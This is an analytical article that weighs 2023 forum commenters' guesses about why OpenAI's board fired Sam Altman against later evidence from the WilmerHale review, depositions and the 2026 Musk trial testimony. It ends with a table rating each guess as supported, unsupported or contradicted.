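She was therefore describing her own role as much as Altman's, and she had an interest in making hers sound decisive. But she had said much the same in testimony for a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* quotes her saying OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". That is easy to believe, since 97% of the staff were threatening to leave.

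Toner remembers Murati as less decisive. In a deposition, Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own position would help determine the outcome.

### Careers after the crisis

One commenter thought the directors had "essentially terminated their private sector careers", because no company would want them on its board. A user in the other discussion agreed that they had made themselves "un-boardable" but was sure they would not resign.

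D'Angelo is the clearest counterexample, since he never left OpenAI's board. Sutskever lost his board seat and left OpenAI in May 2024. The next month he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. Investors valued it at $32 billion the following year. Toner's career had not depended on company boards. She stayed at Georgetown University and became interim head of her research centre in 2025. The prediction may still hold for her and McCauley if it covers only board seats at large companies.

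The loss of talent that commenters had feared came after Altman's return. Pachocki, who had resigned in support of Altman, replaced Sutskever as chief scientist. In September 2024, Murati, the chief research officer Bob McGrew, and a research vice president, Barret Zoph, left. Altman told the staff that the three had decided independently and amicably. A former employee told Fortune (2024) that "with no Ilya, it's a different company", and the magazine wrote that by then many of OpenAI's leaders had arrived after the crisis, often from large technology companies.

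Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, which investors valued at $12 billion. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that several key employees had quit within a week and gone back to OpenAI.

### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

One commenter, who had read that the firing surprised Microsoft, expected the company to reconsider relying on a small board with strong and unpredictable views. The commenter also suggested splitting OpenAI between Sutskever and Altman. Somebody replied with a joke about lowering the commenter's "temperature", the setting that controls how random a language model's output is.

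For two days, Microsoft nearly created the second half of that split. Once Altman was back, it stayed with OpenAI and accepted the observer seat on its board, which gave it earlier warning of the board's plans but no power to block them. It gave up the seat in July 2024. By then it had hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, to run a new AI division, which later trained its own models. Microsoft did reduce its dependence on OpenAI, but slowly, and it might have done so without the firing.

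### A return to the mission

Commenters who thought the board had acted on principle expected OpenAI to change course. One wrote that Altman's allies would leave and OpenAI would "go back and focus on mission". In the other discussion, a user wondered whether OpenAI would start releasing its models to the public again.

This prediction was the least successful. Even Shear, whom the directors had chosen, said he had their support for commercialising OpenAI's work. On his return, Altman listed research and safety as the first priority and continuing to improve and sell products as the second. He wrote that "great products are the best way" to let people share in the benefits of AI.

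OpenAI later changed the legal structure that had allowed the board to fire him. In October 2025 it finished converting its capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Investors now hold ordinary shares, with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit kept control, so its directors could in principle dismiss a chief executive again. But its large stake gives it a financial interest in growth that the independent directors of 2023 did not have.

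Musk asked a court to undo the conversion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he also wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages and the removal of Altman and Brockman. Local television station KTVU reported in *Live updates* that the federal jury had sided with Altman.

One commenter, who ran a nonprofit, predicted part of this in 2023. They thought Altman and Brockman had wanted a for-profit company all along and were "going to make one now", with a board that left them more control, but assumed the two would have to leave OpenAI to do it.

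## What later evidence says about the cause

For months after the firing, people close to OpenAI's board mostly said what had not caused it. The directors' own reasons became public later, in a 2024 interview and then in sworn testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit.

### Early denials and a report about Q*

The day after the firing, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees in a memo that the board had not fired Altman because of "malfeasance" or the company's finances, safety practices or security practices. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the directors. Lightcap was not on the board, so he could only pass on what its members had told him.

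Shear, the second interim chief executive, wrote publicly that he had checked the directors' reasons before taking the job. He said they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety and that their reasoning was completely different, but he did not say what it was. Shear is a better witness than Lightcap because the people who made the decision hired him. Neither man was under oath, though, and by denying only a "specific" disagreement, Shear did not rule out a general distrust of how Altman handled safety.

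On November 22, Reuters reported that several researchers had sent the board a letter before the firing, warning it about a discovery. The discovery involved a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve grade-school math problems. This resembled the hidden breakthrough that commenters had imagined, but Reuters relied on unnamed sources, had not seen the letter, and described it as one grievance among several. The Verge then cited a source who said the board had never received the letter. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever have since given other reasons for their votes.

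### The law firm's review

On December 8, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the investigation that Altman had agreed to. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings the following March.

WilmerHale found that the directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, and that their public post gave their reasons accurately. This counts against theories that the complaint about candor was a cover story. It establishes only that the directors believed Altman had deceived people, not that he had. The firm also found that they acted in a hurry, "without a full inquiry" and without letting him answer their concerns, so the "deliberative review process" described in the announcement was less thorough than it sounded.

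The finding that helped Altman most was that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but directors may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require removal.

Taylor told reporters that the cause was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop (2024), which also noted that OpenAI had not published the report. Outsiders therefore can't tell which incidents the lawyers examined or whom they believed. The new directors who commissioned the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to leave would have undone that deal. Sutskever later said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers.

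Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the firing, was less satisfied and complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened, according to a live blog of the Musk trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis is hardly neutral, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Still, she was right that the public had seen only a summary.

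### Toner's account

Toner gave her reasons in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She was not under oath, but she later repeated some of them in a deposition. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that "after years of this kind of thing" all four directors had concluded that they couldn't believe what Altman told them. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Taylor told the podcast he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject, and pointed to WilmerHale's findings.

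Her best-known example was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the board had learned about on Twitter. In her deposition, quoted by the Daily Journal, she added that this had not surprised her because she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things". Zilis supported her, testifying that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research preview and did not foresee its success, which makes its failure to tell the board easier to excuse. At the trial, Altman gave a general answer to such complaints. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) quotes him as saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and referring to "misunderstandings".

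Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes and had not told it that he owned the company's startup fund, which invests in young AI companies.

Toner also said that two OpenAI executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman, and brought screenshots to support this (Zeff, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*). By her account, the executives themselves used the phrase "psychological abuse". Taylor again pointed to the review in response, but its summary does not mention their complaint.

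Toner said the conflict peaked over a paper she co-published that October, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her off the board. Sutskever later testified that he considered the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, discussed her departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. Altman was not alone in wanting her to leave, but that does not settle whether he lied to the other directors.

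### Sutskever's memo

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on October 1, 2025. A partial copy, the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, gives the fullest view of the evidence the directors had. Before the firing, the independent directors had asked him for screenshots to support his complaints. He thought the request probably came from D'Angelo. Sutskever recommended firing Altman and sent the directors a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another.

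Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

The memo's weakness was its sourcing. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. The memo alleged that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Lightcap had told Murati this, and Murati had told Sutskever, who never asked Lightcap about it. The memo also named several colleagues the directors might want to question, but Sutskever knew of no discussion about questioning them. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

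Some of the alleged lying also resembled ordinary office politics. In one episode, Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another, he neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, which Sutskever criticized as indecision. Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until several directors left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he later told the jury he had spent about a year gathering evidence, which is more definite than anything in the deposition on that point. He called the board's process "rushed" and blamed the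 directors' inexperience.

Sutskever had reasons to go easy on Altman. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which he valued at about $7 billion at the trial, and he believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. He did not withdraw the accusation even so, which gives it some weight. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Why Sam Altman Was Booted From OpenAI, According To New Testimony* that the review had "fully examined" these claims.

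The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation described the dossier as about 70 pages long and the work of Sutskever and others. The larger figure may include other documents, such as the memo about Brockman, but it is not clear what the magazine counted. Its reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, also obtained notes by Amodei. They found "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei, who now runs a competitor, had left OpenAI well before the firing, so his notes can show an older pattern but not what prompted the vote. The magazine also reported that Altman recalled the new directors receiving oral briefings about the WilmerHale investigation, and that a person involved disputed this.

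### Testimony at the trial

In April and May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, heard sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit from several people involved in the firing. Toner, McCauley and Murati appeared in recorded depositions, while Sutskever and Altman testified in person.

Toner again attributed the firing to a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, saying there was "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley sorted the board's worries into three "buckets", which Piedmont Exedra lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns raised by senior managers. She also spoke of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Altman replied that he had not heard her testimony, according to Futurism.

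Murati's evidence was the most damaging in some ways, because she had worked closely with Altman and had wanted him back. She testified that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person". Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that she answered "Not always" when asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023. But she also thought the board's process could not be trusted, and had pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully, even though much of their evidence had come from her.

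These witnesses agree, but their accounts are not fully independent. Toner traced the firing to Sutskever's first approach, and Sutskever had relied heavily on Murati. The two executives in Toner's podcast account were probably Sutskever and Murati. However, the directors knew firsthand that they had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo listed the former colleagues who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them, and Altman said he disagreed with them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed the affair on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He also said that the directors had told him only that he was not consistently candid and would not explain further, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). The evidence favours him on that last point, since WilmerHale also found that he had no opportunity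 to respond.

### What the verdict settled

The jury found for OpenAI on May 18 after less than two hours, on the grounds that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so it did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but Michigan Public (2026) reports that she agreed with it and dismissed the case.

The jurors did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity and whether its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors found that Musk had filed both claims too late, so they did not consider whether Microsoft had helped. Nobody had asked them to decide whether the firing was justified or whether Altman had lied to his directors, so OpenAI's victory is not evidence for either side of that dispute.

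### Whether safety was a reason

The evidence conflicts mainly on safety. According to the published summary, WilmerHale found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The firm also ruled out, as causes, concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners. Yet Toner said Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes, and Murati testified about a false statement on a safety approval.

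Murati's example involved the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. Altman told her that OpenAI's legal team had decided a new model did not need the board's review. Asked under oath whether Altman had told the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly relayed. *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026), a Shopifreaks newsletter item, quotes her as saying that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

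Sutskever's memo had a section on the same episode, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, the model OpenAI announced at DevDay. But he had never spoken to Kwon, and he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. His memo repeats Murati's account and cannot confirm it. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's side paid to testify, could not confirm it either. He said no board should accept such conduct, but he was assuming the facts were as Musk's lawyer described them.

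The evidence is consistent if the directors may have objected to dishonesty without believing a product was dangerous. A director could consider GPT-4 Turbo safe and still object if the chief executive had misreported a lawyer's advice about it. The review's finding would then mean that no dangerous product had prompted the firing, which would also fit Shear's careful wording. This is probably most of the explanation, since all the directors who have spoken made trust central to their case.

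It does not remove the conflict entirely. The board's job was to ensure that OpenAI developed AGI safely, and it could not do that with false information about safety checks. McCauley testified that the board's doubts about oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the jury that Altman's conduct was bad for the safe development of AGI. These directors' distrust of Altman was hard to separate from their worry about safety, but the summary treats the two as alternatives. The full findings might show how the lawyers distinguished them.

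### The startup fund and the guess about hidden interests

Commenters who suspected Altman of an undisclosed side arrangement came close to Toner's charge about the startup fund, though most of them had pictured a hidden stake in OpenAI itself. The fund held stakes in other startups, and Altman's legal ownership of it did not necessarily entitle him to its profits. He testified that he never received any money from it. He said he was only "temporarily" its general partner, the position that controls such a fund, because giving the role to an executive with OpenAI equity would have had tax consequences. OpenAI transferred control to somebody else in 2024. Even if his explanation is true, it addresses the suspicion that he profited but not Toner's complaint that the board should have known about the arrangement.

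Molo raised two other matters that bear on the guess. In 2023 Altman had told the Senate that he held no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning his indirect interest through another investment. Commenters already knew of an indirect interest from OpenAI's website, so it was not hidden from the board. Molo also attacked OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had invested. Zilis had objected to one proposed deal, with the nuclear energy company Helion, partly because Helion had no product yet. Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had stepped aside from decisions where appropriate. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy when the review ended, which suggests the old policy needed improvement but does not prove that Altman had broken it.

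### The guesses against the evidence

Several guesses below are marked "contradicted" mainly because of WilmerHale's summary, and would be worth reconsidering if the full findings turned out to differ from it. "Unsupported" means only that no good evidence has appeared.

| Guess in the thread | Judgement | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One terrible act | Contradicted | Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" |
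| Patience that ran out after many smaller matters | Supported | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever described a pattern under oath |
| A secret deal with Microsoft | Unsupported | No director has described one, and WilmerHale ruled out statements to business partners |
| A Microsoft plot against Altman | Contradicted | Microsoft offered him a job, and Nadella helped to bring him back |
| A secret military contract | Unsupported | No director has mentioned one |
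| Hidden losses, or a covered-up data leak | Contradicted | Lightcap and WilmerHale both ruled out finances and security |
| Hidden shares in OpenAI, or control of the nonprofit | Unsupported | Toner's charge concerned the startup fund |
| An undisclosed side arrangement | Partly supported | Toner said Altman hid his ownership of the fund; he denies receiving money from it |
| Illegal or copyrighted training data | Unsupported | No director has given this as a reason |
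| A hidden breakthrough | Unsupported | The Q* report relied on unnamed sources, and the directors gave other reasons |
| Exaggerated claims to investors | Contradicted | WilmerHale ruled out statements to investors |
| Growth at the expense of the mission | Partly supported | Directors complained of weak oversight and misinformation about safety, but WilmerHale ruled out the pace of development |
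| A boardroom power struggle | Partly supported | Sutskever waited for a favourable board, but the other directors had complaints of their own |
| A personal scandal | Unsupported | No director has named the personal allegations as a reason |
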